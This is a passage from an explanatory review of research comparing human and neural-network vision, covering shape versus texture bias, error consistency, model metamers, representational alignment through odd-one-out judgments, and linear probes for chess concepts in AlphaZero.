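| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In a control experiment, people whom the researchers told to ignore the shape and go by texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

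Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and for several years this was the usual account of how networks and people differ. They attributed the bias to the training data, not the networks' design. A network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches, with no information about how they fit together, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Training on ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn overall shape.

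To change this, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The small-patch network scored only 10.0% when trained and tested on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of cue conflicts, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the test:

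- The textures were not pure. They carried colours and pieces of outline from their source images. The texture for "bottle", for example, was a picture of many bottles side by side.
- The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

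Their own experiment weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph, without introducing a conflicting one, and measures how much accuracy remains. Cutting the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts its global shape. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduces texture, and converting the photograph to greyscale removes colour.

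Twenty people classified photographs from 16 categories by choosing from a list of names. Each category had 50 photographs, and each person saw only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
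| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The shuffled squares keep nearly all of the original texture, so a network that used only texture would lose little accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on local shape. Modern training, with a longer schedule, more varied alterations of the images and stronger regularisation, raised the share of accuracy it kept from 28% to 62% without changing the architecture. The network closest to people was CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions.

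The columns are hard to compare because the alterations are not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter leaves about half the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A filter that removed all the texture might have reduced accuracy more. Shuffling also creates seams that ordinary photographs don't have. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern training includes similar alterations, which may account for part of the improvement. Comparing observers within a column is safer. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%, so the network depended on texture more than people did.

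### Preference and reliance

The conflict experiment measures preference, or which cue an observer follows when two cues point to different answers, while the suppression experiment measures reliance, or how much accuracy an observer loses without a cue. A network that prefers texture can therefore still rely on shape.

Suppose a network adds up points for each class and recognises a cat if "cat" gets more than 1.5 points. In an ordinary photograph, the cat's shape contributes 2 points and its fur contributes 1. Without the fur, the total is 2 and the network still recognises the cat. Without the shape, the total is 1 and the network fails, so it relies on shape. A conflict image keeps the cat's shape but has elephant skin across the whole picture, which is three times the area of the cat. If the texture's contribution grows in proportion to its area, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets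 2, so the network classifies the image as an elephant. Covering more pixels made the texture more available, much as enlarging the circle did in Hermann and colleagues' images.

The 2018 result still shows that the networks it tested followed texture far more often than people did when texture and shape conflicted. It doesn't show that they recognised ordinary photographs mainly by texture, and the suppression results are evidence against that. Training on repainted photographs had already shown that convolutions don't make the preference for texture inevitable.

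The size of the preference is uncertain too. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the cues in the 2018 images. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also note that the shape-bias score doesn't reflect how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

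Kim and colleagues built a new set of images that each show one clear cue, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the correct class. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. This supports the view that the old test exaggerated the preference, but the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. The new images contain no conflict between shape and texture. Kim and colleagues also chose ten categories that people recognise best by shape and ten by texture, which makes a result near 0.5 more likely.

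Larger models behaved more like people on the original test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match to human shape bias up to that time. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that take text as well as images. It found that asking about texture made them choose texture more often, while a neutral question often gave much the same result as asking about shape.

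Current models still weigh some cues differently from people, but no single bias describes them all. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested recent vision-language models and more than 54,000 people on seven kinds of conflict between cues. When an image combined the blurry structure of one object with the fine detail of another, people chose the blurry one 79.5% of the time, while four of the models chose it between 42% and 60% of the time. When a word covered a picture of a different object, people named the pictured object 67.5% of the time, and the same four models did so between 57% and 93% of the time.

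Prompts could make the four vision-language models follow either the word or the object more than 96% of the time. When asked to go by coarse structure or by fine detail, the models chose the requested cue at most 68% of the time. Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the cues that were hard to select by prompting were also hard to read from the visual information that reaches the language model. A prompt can't easily select a cue that the image-processing layers have mostly discarded.

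### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies would predict by chance. If the observers recognise objects in the same way, they should find the same images difficult. Unlike cue-conflict tests, this measure doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which cues to compare.

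Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two accuracies. If the errors were independent, the observers would both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both observers fail on exactly the same images.

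Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right. If their errors were independent, they would both fail on about 4 images, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If they instead both fail on 12, they are both right on 72, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84 and $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when accuracies are equal, $\kappa$ can be read as a copying rate. We would expect a value of 0.5 if the network copied the person's result on half the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

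Unequal accuracies limit how high $\kappa$ can go. If the network gets 95 images right and the person still gets 80, they can share at most the network's five errors. If they share all five, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.85, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.77 and $\kappa$ is only 0.35. A network can therefore seem less like people just because it has become more accurate.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that the networks made much the same errors as one another, but that these errors had little to do with people's. On the cue-conflict images, the average $\kappa$ was 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, did no better with people, at 0.066, but its $\kappa$ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. On line drawings, two networks with very different depths and connections reached 0.793 with each other.

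*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual or distorted images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, though people had only a fifth of a second to look at each image. Networks trained on between 14 million and a billion images were often more consistent with people than those trained on about a million, but they still failed on different images from people.

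A stronger preference for shape didn't reliably lead networks to make errors like people's. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training on altered images raised a ResNet's shape bias but made its errors less consistent with people's. In the 2021 comparison of 52 networks, training against adversarial attacks also raised shape bias, but rotating images by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%.

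*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on images from across the web, found that models' consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. These figures are higher than those from 2020, but the images were different, so the difference doesn't measure improvement. Estimates of $\kappa$ are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, and they recommend using at least 1,000. When they reanalysed the data from the 52 networks, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than with networks, but every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

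### How difficulty changes the comparison

An average over many distortions can also hide differences between easy and hard images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the same human data by placing each distortion on a scale of difficulty for people. They convert an accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$ and define the score of a distortion as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

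where $\bar{l}$ is the average converted accuracy and $s$ is its standard deviation on undistorted images. For example, if accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the converted value falls from 2.94 to 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is −3.1. A blur and a loss of contrast with the same score are equally hard for people, even though they look nothing alike.

The scores fell into four groups. Xu and colleagues left out the hardest group because people were only guessing, so there was no meaningful human pattern for a model to match. They compared models on the two middle groups using both error consistency and how often two observers give the same wrong answer.

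On moderately difficult images, vision-language models and convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate. On severely degraded images, vision-language models and vision transformers matched human errors better than convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion may leave both shape and texture partly intact, so observers that use different cues can still find the same images hard. Severe distortion may destroy the fine detail that convolutional networks depend on.

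No model matched the agreement between people at either level. The vision-language models tested were versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, so the result doesn't show how close the much larger models of 2026 come to that agreement.

### Images that match only for the network

Error consistency compares answers, but two observers can give the same answer while ignoring different details of the image. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people because they produce the same response in the eye. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed metamers for networks, which are images that produce nearly the same activations as a natural photograph.

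They record the activations $f_k(x_0)$ that a photograph $x_0$ produces at layer $k$. Starting from random noise, they then adjust the pixels of a new image $x$ by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed, to minimise

$$\frac{\|f_k(x) - f_k(x_0)\|}{\|f_k(x_0)\|}$$

Many different images can produce the same activations because layers discard information. If a layer only added two pixels together, the pairs (3, 5) and (8, 0) would both give 8. When two images produce the same activations at one layer, they also do so at every later layer, so the network gives them the same label.

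A network has to discard some details to give the same answer for a cat on the left of a photograph and a cat on the right. If it discarded only details that people also ignore, people should recognise the metamers too. Feather and colleagues tested this by asking people to sort metamers into 16 categories. People could recognise metamers from early layers, but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger datasets. Metamers of speech-recognition networks also sounded like noise to people.

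These images are the reverse of adversarial examples, because the picture changes for people but not for the network. They also aren't evidence of overfitting, since a network can classify new photographs accurately even if it would give the same labels to patterns of noise that a camera is unlikely to record.

Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so labels aren't the cause. Training on the repainted ImageNet photographs did not make the metamers easier to recognise, so texture bias isn't the cause either. Training against adversarial attacks did help, but training with random changes of the same size did not. People still found late-layer metamers from the attack-trained networks much harder to recognise than natural photographs. Among these networks, the ones that resisted attacks best did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers.

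Much of the mismatch is specific to each network. Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people could not recognise, so the original network was insensitive to details that the others used. An image made to match a photograph in several networks at once can't depend on the peculiarities of just one. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that such images generally score higher on computed measures of recognisability, though it did not test this on people.

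The search method also affects which images researchers find. Feather and colleagues started from noise and required only that the activations match. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead searched for images that are as far as possible from the original in a chosen layer but still produce the network's original response. For late layers of standard networks, people recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. Networks therefore respond to some unrecognisable images as they would to a photograph, but their response also stays the same under some large changes that leave the object recognisable to people.

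## How people and networks group the same images

A person and a network can give every image the same label and still group the images differently. People know that a fox is more like a cat than like a starfish, but a classifier's list of labels doesn't contain that fact. To find out how a network organises images, researchers look at its representations, the lists of internal activations it produces for each image. A network's representational alignment with people is how closely the similarities between those lists match the similarities people report.

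### The odd-one-out task

Much of this research uses the odd-one-out task, in which people see three images and choose the one least like the other two. Each choice shows which two images the person finds most similar, without requiring an explanation or a rating. Researchers use many trials to estimate the similarity of two images as the probability that people choose neither as the odd one out, averaged over different third images.

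A network can answer from its representations alone. Researchers record the activations $z$ that each image produces in one of the last layers and calculate the dot product for every pair:

$$S_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$$

The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the network's odd one out.

Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of picking the odd one out from images of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat, apparently because they rely on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

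| Image | Mammal | Sandy background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox | 1 | 2 |
| Starfish | 0 | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |

The dot products are 4 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for starfish and cat, so the network picks the cat as the odd one out. If the mammal unit's activations were three times as large, the dot product for fox and cat would be 9 and the network would pick the starfish. A network can therefore represent the property that people use and still group the images differently from them, because it gives that property too little weight.

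### Meaning and appearance

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the task to find out which properties people and a network rely on (*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, 2025). The human data were 4.7 million choices about photographs of 1,854 objects from THINGS, a public collection. The network was VGG-16, which had chosen texture most often in the cue-conflict test. The researchers gave it 13 photographs of each object and simulated 20 million choices.

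They then fitted a short list of numbers to each image so that the lists would predict the choices. The numbers could not be negative and most had to be close to zero, so that each position in the list, called a dimension, would stand for a property that an image either has to some degree or lacks. They started with 150 dimensions and removed those that applied to hardly any image, which left 68 for people and 70 for the network.

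Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each was about meaning (such as food), appearance (such as round or green), or both. People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, while many more of the network's were about appearance or both. The same was true of four other networks, though the difference was smaller for the caption-trained CLIP.

Many of the network's dimensions still looked easy to interpret, and the usual tests supported the labels people gave them. Heatmaps highlighted relevant parts of the photographs, and images generated to score highly on a dimension matched its label. Changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly changed the scores as expected.

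The network's dimensions matched the human ones less closely when the two were compared directly. The best-matched pairs had a correlation of up to 0.80, but the correlation fell steadily for the rest. The overall correlation between the human and network similarities was 0.55. On the network dimension that corresponded to the human dimension for animals, some photographs of animals scored very low, while some cages, mesh and natural objects scored high.

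The earlier tests could easily miss this. If a dimension's highest-scoring photographs all show animals, people will label it "animals", even if an empty cage also scores high. A visual pattern that often appears with animals in photographs could produce such a dimension. To find the difference, Mahner and colleagues had to look for photographs that scored high on one observer's dimension and low on the other's.

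For a sizable share of triplets, people and the network chose the same image because of different dimensions, so the difference doesn't always show up in the answers. The task also measures judgments of similarity, which may draw on knowledge that people don't need for recognising an object. Mahner and colleagues allow that people, too, may recognise objects mainly by their appearance.

### Good at boundaries, poor at broad categories

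In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected new judgments from 473 people on three kinds of triplet to find where the disagreement is greatest. Broad triplets contain images from three categories, fine triplets contain three images from one category, and boundary triplets contain two images from one category and one from another. The table shows how often a model's choice matched the majority choice of the people who saw the triplet, which would happen 33% of the time by guessing.

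| Observer | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, compared with one another | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet labels | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with captions | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked in words | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |

The standard vision models scored between 35% and 57% on broad triplets. ViT-L, the largest of three transformers trained on ImageNet labels, did little better than guessing. The smallest of the three did better, at 40.1%.

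The usual training loss helps explain how ViT-L could be so good at category boundaries and so poor at broad comparisons. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is $-\ln p_{\text{cat}}$, where $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability the network gives to "cat". The loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "fox" or "starfish", so it doesn't directly reward the network for placing cats closer to foxes than to starfish.

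### Training on simulated human judgments

The obvious remedy is to train networks on the human choices, but THINGS supplies those for only 1,854 photographs. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried it, the networks overfitted. In almost all cases they became worse than before at learning ImageNet classes from a single example. The researchers therefore used the human choices to adjust one strong model, the teacher, and used the teacher to generate a much larger dataset, which they call AligNet. The method has three steps:

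1. They froze the teacher, a large version of SigLIP, and fitted a linear map $z' = Wz + b$ to its representations so that the new similarities predicted human choices. A penalty kept $W$ close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that images which were already close together stayed close. The teacher's agreement with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Disagreement among people sets a ceiling of about 67%.
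2. They sorted ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs into clusters using the teacher's new representations, and drew 10 million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave every pair a probability of being the most similar.
3. They trained other networks, the students, to produce the same probabilities. A second penalty kept each student's weights near their starting values.

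The probabilities come from the dot products:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how confident they are. For each triplet, the student's loss is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p^{\text{teacher}} \ln\frac{p^{\text{teacher}}}{p^{\text{student}}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, the two-unit network gives the pair of fox and starfish a probability of 94% and the pair of fox and cat 5%. If the teacher gives these pairs 15% and 80%, the loss is 2.05. Tripling the mammal unit's activations lowers the loss to 0.59. Some loss remains because the network is now more confident than the teacher.

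After this training, all the students matched the majority on 66% to 69% of broad triplets. This is higher than the 62% for people only because the students are scored on predicting the most popular answer, while each person is compared with the other people. If four of five people choose the starfish, a model that also chooses it scores 100%, but the people average 80% because the fifth doesn't match the other four. The students were also less certain about the broad triplets that took people longer, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.51, compared with at most 0.18 before the training.

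The students improved on other tasks too. In one-shot learning, where a classifier on top of the frozen network gets a single labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. The students also did better on BREEDS, a set of tests for distribution shift in which a classifier might learn "dog" from dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, they gained up to 9.5 percentage points.

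### Human-like features or extra supervision?

These gains don't show that human-like features generalise better, because the students also received 10 million training examples from a stronger model. To separate the two explanations, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been adjusted to human choices. The results for broad triplets were:

| Student | Before | Unadjusted teacher | Adjusted teacher |
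| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

The human data matter for agreement with people, and learning from the unadjusted teacher made DINOv2 less like people. For one-shot learning, though, most of the gain remained without any human data. The adjusted teacher gave better results than the unadjusted one in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small margin. The method of choosing triplets mattered more, since drawing them at random instead of from clusters made one-shot accuracy consistently and substantially worse.

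The case that human structure helps is somewhat stronger under distribution shift. Even the teacher, which generated AligNet, did better on BREEDS after training on it, and some students did better than the teacher on one of the tests. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the human data play a larger role here.

However, BREEDS tests something very close to what the students learned from AligNet. Its categories come from ImageNet, so AligNet had already trained the students to match the teacher on how similar dalmatians are to poodles, for example. A network trained only on AligNet, starting from random weights, did nearly as well on BREEDS as the pretrained students. But on one-shot ImageNet classification, it scored about 27%, compared with 56% for a pretrained student of the same size.

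Features that group images as people do should help most with new tasks that involve sorting images into categories people invented, as most of these benchmarks do. On corrupted images and on artistic renditions such as sketches, the students improved slightly on average, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse.

### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Networks can also become more like people with far less supervision. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) replaced ImageNet's 1,000 labels with as few as two. They found the directions in which CLIP's representations of the photographs varied most. Splitting the photographs in half along each of the first three directions gave eight classes, and they trained networks from scratch to predict these classes.

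A simple network trained on the eight classes matched human similarity judgments better than the same network trained on all 1,000, and better than every pretrained model tested, including CLIP itself. The advantage over the 1,000-class network held for 82% of the objects in THINGS. Even with about 1% of the training photographs, networks trained on such coarse classes matched people better than the 1,000-class network did with all of them.

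The choice of classes affected how well the results matched people. Classes based on raw pixel values produced a poor match with brain activity. The researchers also defined eight classes by hand, using the distinctions between natural and artificial, small and large, and indoor and outdoor. These produced a better match with human judgments than the original 1,000 classes, but a slightly worse one than the classes from CLIP.

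Mehta and Bonner conclude that human-like representations can emerge from surprisingly simple objectives. However, much of the human structure is already in the labels. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and the researchers chose the three hand-made distinctions because those distinctions are known to organise the human visual system. Telling eight broad classes apart also hardly requires a network to learn the difference between two breeds of dog, and Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people must need further learning to do that.

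Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that training on more classes improves a network's match with people, based on a comparison between ImageNet and Ecoset, an image collection with fewer classes (565). But when trained on Ecoset, three of the four network designs they tested matched people better on broad triplets, and three of the four matched people less well at category boundaries. The two collections contain different images, so the number of classes may not explain these differences, but the results fit the idea that networks learn broad groupings from coarse labels and boundaries from fine ones.

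How a network has to use its features may also matter. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work out new concepts, such as small animals or kitchen objects, from short sequences of examples. The model's representations predicted human odd-one-out choices better than those of the image networks it was built on, without any training on human choices. A control model that learned the same concepts as fixed tasks usually did worse, so exposure to the concepts doesn't fully explain the improvement. The concepts again came from CLIP.

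### Do networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, despite differences in design, objective and data, and even between image models and text models. If all good networks ended up with the same representation, the choice of objective would matter much less.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, summarise several challenges to the idea that different models converge on similar representations. Gröger and colleagues argue that larger width and depth inflate the similarity scores, and that the real similarity is mostly in which items are close neighbours. Depth could inflate the scores if researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best match, because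 deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Kumar and colleagues argue that models with very different representations can behave similarly. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that models of different kinds of data align only when the data share enough information.

There is good evidence that vision models partly converge. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, split the activations of many networks into more than 200,000 dimensions and measured how well other networks could predict each one. Most dimensions were specific to one network, but a small number appeared in nearly all of them, even when the networks had different designs or tasks. These shared dimensions also best matched brain activity in eight people looking at the same photographs. Untrained networks shared dimensions too, but those matched brain activity much less well.

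Mahner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 162 vision models, each described by 50 dimensions. They scored every dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other models, with 1 for a perfect match. The highest score was 0.54, compared with a realistic maximum of 0.84, which is what repeated analyses of a single model typically reached. Human raters could see no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared ones. The shared dimensions were mostly about meaning.

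Models with more widely shared dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76, but their accuracy was modest. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of choices on average and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Scale did not explain the convergence. How widely a model's dimensions were shared barely correlated with its number of weights (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04), and architecture made no significant difference. This counts against the hypothesis for vision models of this kind, although the study compared individual dimensions, not whole representations. In one controlled comparison of networks with the same design and training images, the training objective had a clear effect, and the networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions.

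Some of the agreement may arise because people built these models for tasks they find useful and chose test images of everyday objects. Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as "far from complete", because the dimensions specific to one model contribute as much to its image similarities as the shared dimensions do.

### How the measure affects the verdict

Representational similarity analysis is a common measure of alignment. Researchers list the similarity of every pair of images for each of two observers, such as a network and a brain, and correlate the lists. Chen and Bonner found that when they reduced each network to its five or ten most widely shared dimensions, its score against the brain stayed about the same or rose slightly. A good score can therefore come from a handful of dimensions, so researchers can infer very little from it about the thousands of others.

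The measure can also make two observers look more different than they are. Suppose people's representations in the fox example are the same as the network's, except that the mammal values are three times as large. The similarity of the fox and the cat is then 9 for people and 1 for the network, while both have a similarity of 4 for the fox and the starfish and 0 for the starfish and the cat. The correlation between the two sets of similarities is only 0.18, even though people and the network agree about which images show mammals and which have a sandy background.

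For this reason, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, compared individual dimensions. They asked vision-language models to rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks, turned the ratings into positions in an eight-dimensional space, and rotated and stretched that space to fit the human one. GPT-4o's ratings matched people's closely on lightness (a correlation of 0.93) and shininess (0.91), but poorly on red or green hue (0.32). With ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80.

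The spaces derived from GPT-4o and Llama 4 even predicted how people sorted rocks into categories better than the space derived from human ratings. But most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisy, so this doesn't mean that the models capture human perception better than people do. The method also stretches each dimension to fit, so a high correlation shows that a model has the dimension, but not that the model weights it as people do.

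Measured agreement between people and networks depends as much on the choice of images as on the formula. ViT-L matches people 94% of the time on boundary triplets and 35% of the time on broad triplets. Three objects drawn at random from THINGS will usually belong to different broad categories, so a test based on such triplets favours networks like Mehta and Bonner's eight-class networks and hardly measures finer distinctions.

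Human similarity also changes with context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, describe a triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When people saw it alongside a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe as the odd one out. A model that ignored the deer grouped the two vehicles and chose the dog. Born and colleagues let the context image $c$ change the weight of each property:

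$$S_{ij|c} = z_i^\top A_c\, z_j$$

A small network takes the context image and outputs the matrix $A_c$. In the fox example, a matrix that multiplied the mammal term by nine would change the odd one out from the cat to the starfish. This method raised accuracy in predicting human choices by up to 15% over a model with fixed similarities. It also helped the student models trained on AligNet, whose representations already matched people's average judgments well but could not change with the context.

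## Human concepts and learned procedures inside networks

Besides comparing similarity judgments, researchers can look inside a network for a concept people use, such as "the king is in check", or try to work out the procedure that produces its answers.

### Linear probes

The usual tool for finding a concept is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. Researchers run many inputs through a trained network, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and label each input according to the concept. They leave the network unchanged and fit only the probe's own weights, $W$ and $b$:

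$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $g$ turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability. If the probe predicts the labels of new inputs well, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A probe's success in reading information from a layer doesn't show that the network uses that information. Suppose one layer of the cow classifier has a unit for shape and a unit for time of day, and the next layer gives the first a weight of 1 and the second 0. A probe can tell day from night perfectly, yet changing the second unit never changes the network's answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in controlled tests that probes accurately extracted properties the task did not need. Such information may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

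A probe's accuracy may also come from what the probe itself learns rather than from the network's features. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that probes can extract a lot of information even from random features, and that a flexible probe can memorise. To correct for this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and subtracted the accuracy on these labels from the accuracy on the real ones. This control can miss a difference that appears when measuring how many bits are needed to encode the labels with the probe's help. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case from Voita and Titov in which a probe scored 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 470.

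To test whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they can replace $h$ with

$$h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

which sets the activations along that direction to zero and leaves the rest alone. They repeat this with new probes until none can find the concept, and compare the effect on the network's answers with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

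Another test pushes the activations along the probe's direction. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, did this with six sizes of the Pythia language model at eight points in training. By step 1,000, probes scored at least 0.99 at every size, where 0.5 is guessing. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, the push affected the answers no more clearly than equally strong pushes in random directions. In four of the other five, it moved the answers the wrong way. A probe can therefore read a concept accurately along a direction that is poor for controlling the model. The models may still have used the information along a different direction or at another layer.

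### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human concepts in its network can't have come from human labels or captions, as those in CLIP may have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched for such concepts using positions from 100,000 human games. The concepts they looked for were parts of the formula that the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions, plus 116 that they programmed themselves.

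They fitted a separate probe for each concept, at each of 20 layers and at many points in training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised large probe weights to limit memorisation. For concepts with numerical values, they scored each probe on 30,000 new positions with

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the probe}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

Probes on the raw board and on an untrained network predicted many concepts poorly, and probes for random labels scored zero. As the network trained, many concepts became much easier to probe after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In a longer 2021 version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues report an $r^2$ above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score from the tenth layer onward after 64,000 steps. The piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts also moved towards the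 ones chess players use.

The match was incomplete, as some concepts, many of them about pawns, were barely readable with probes, though the penalty on the probes may partly explain this. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read during training and then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger. In well-trained networks, it was also easier to read from early layers than from late ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but 50–65% in deeper ones, which they describe as a drift towards "alien representations". McGrath and colleagues suggest, less dramatically, that the network may use a concept in an intermediate step and then discard it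 or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Some of the probe's errors reflected differences between the two programs. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its formula because its search deals with them, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently has to look ahead a little.

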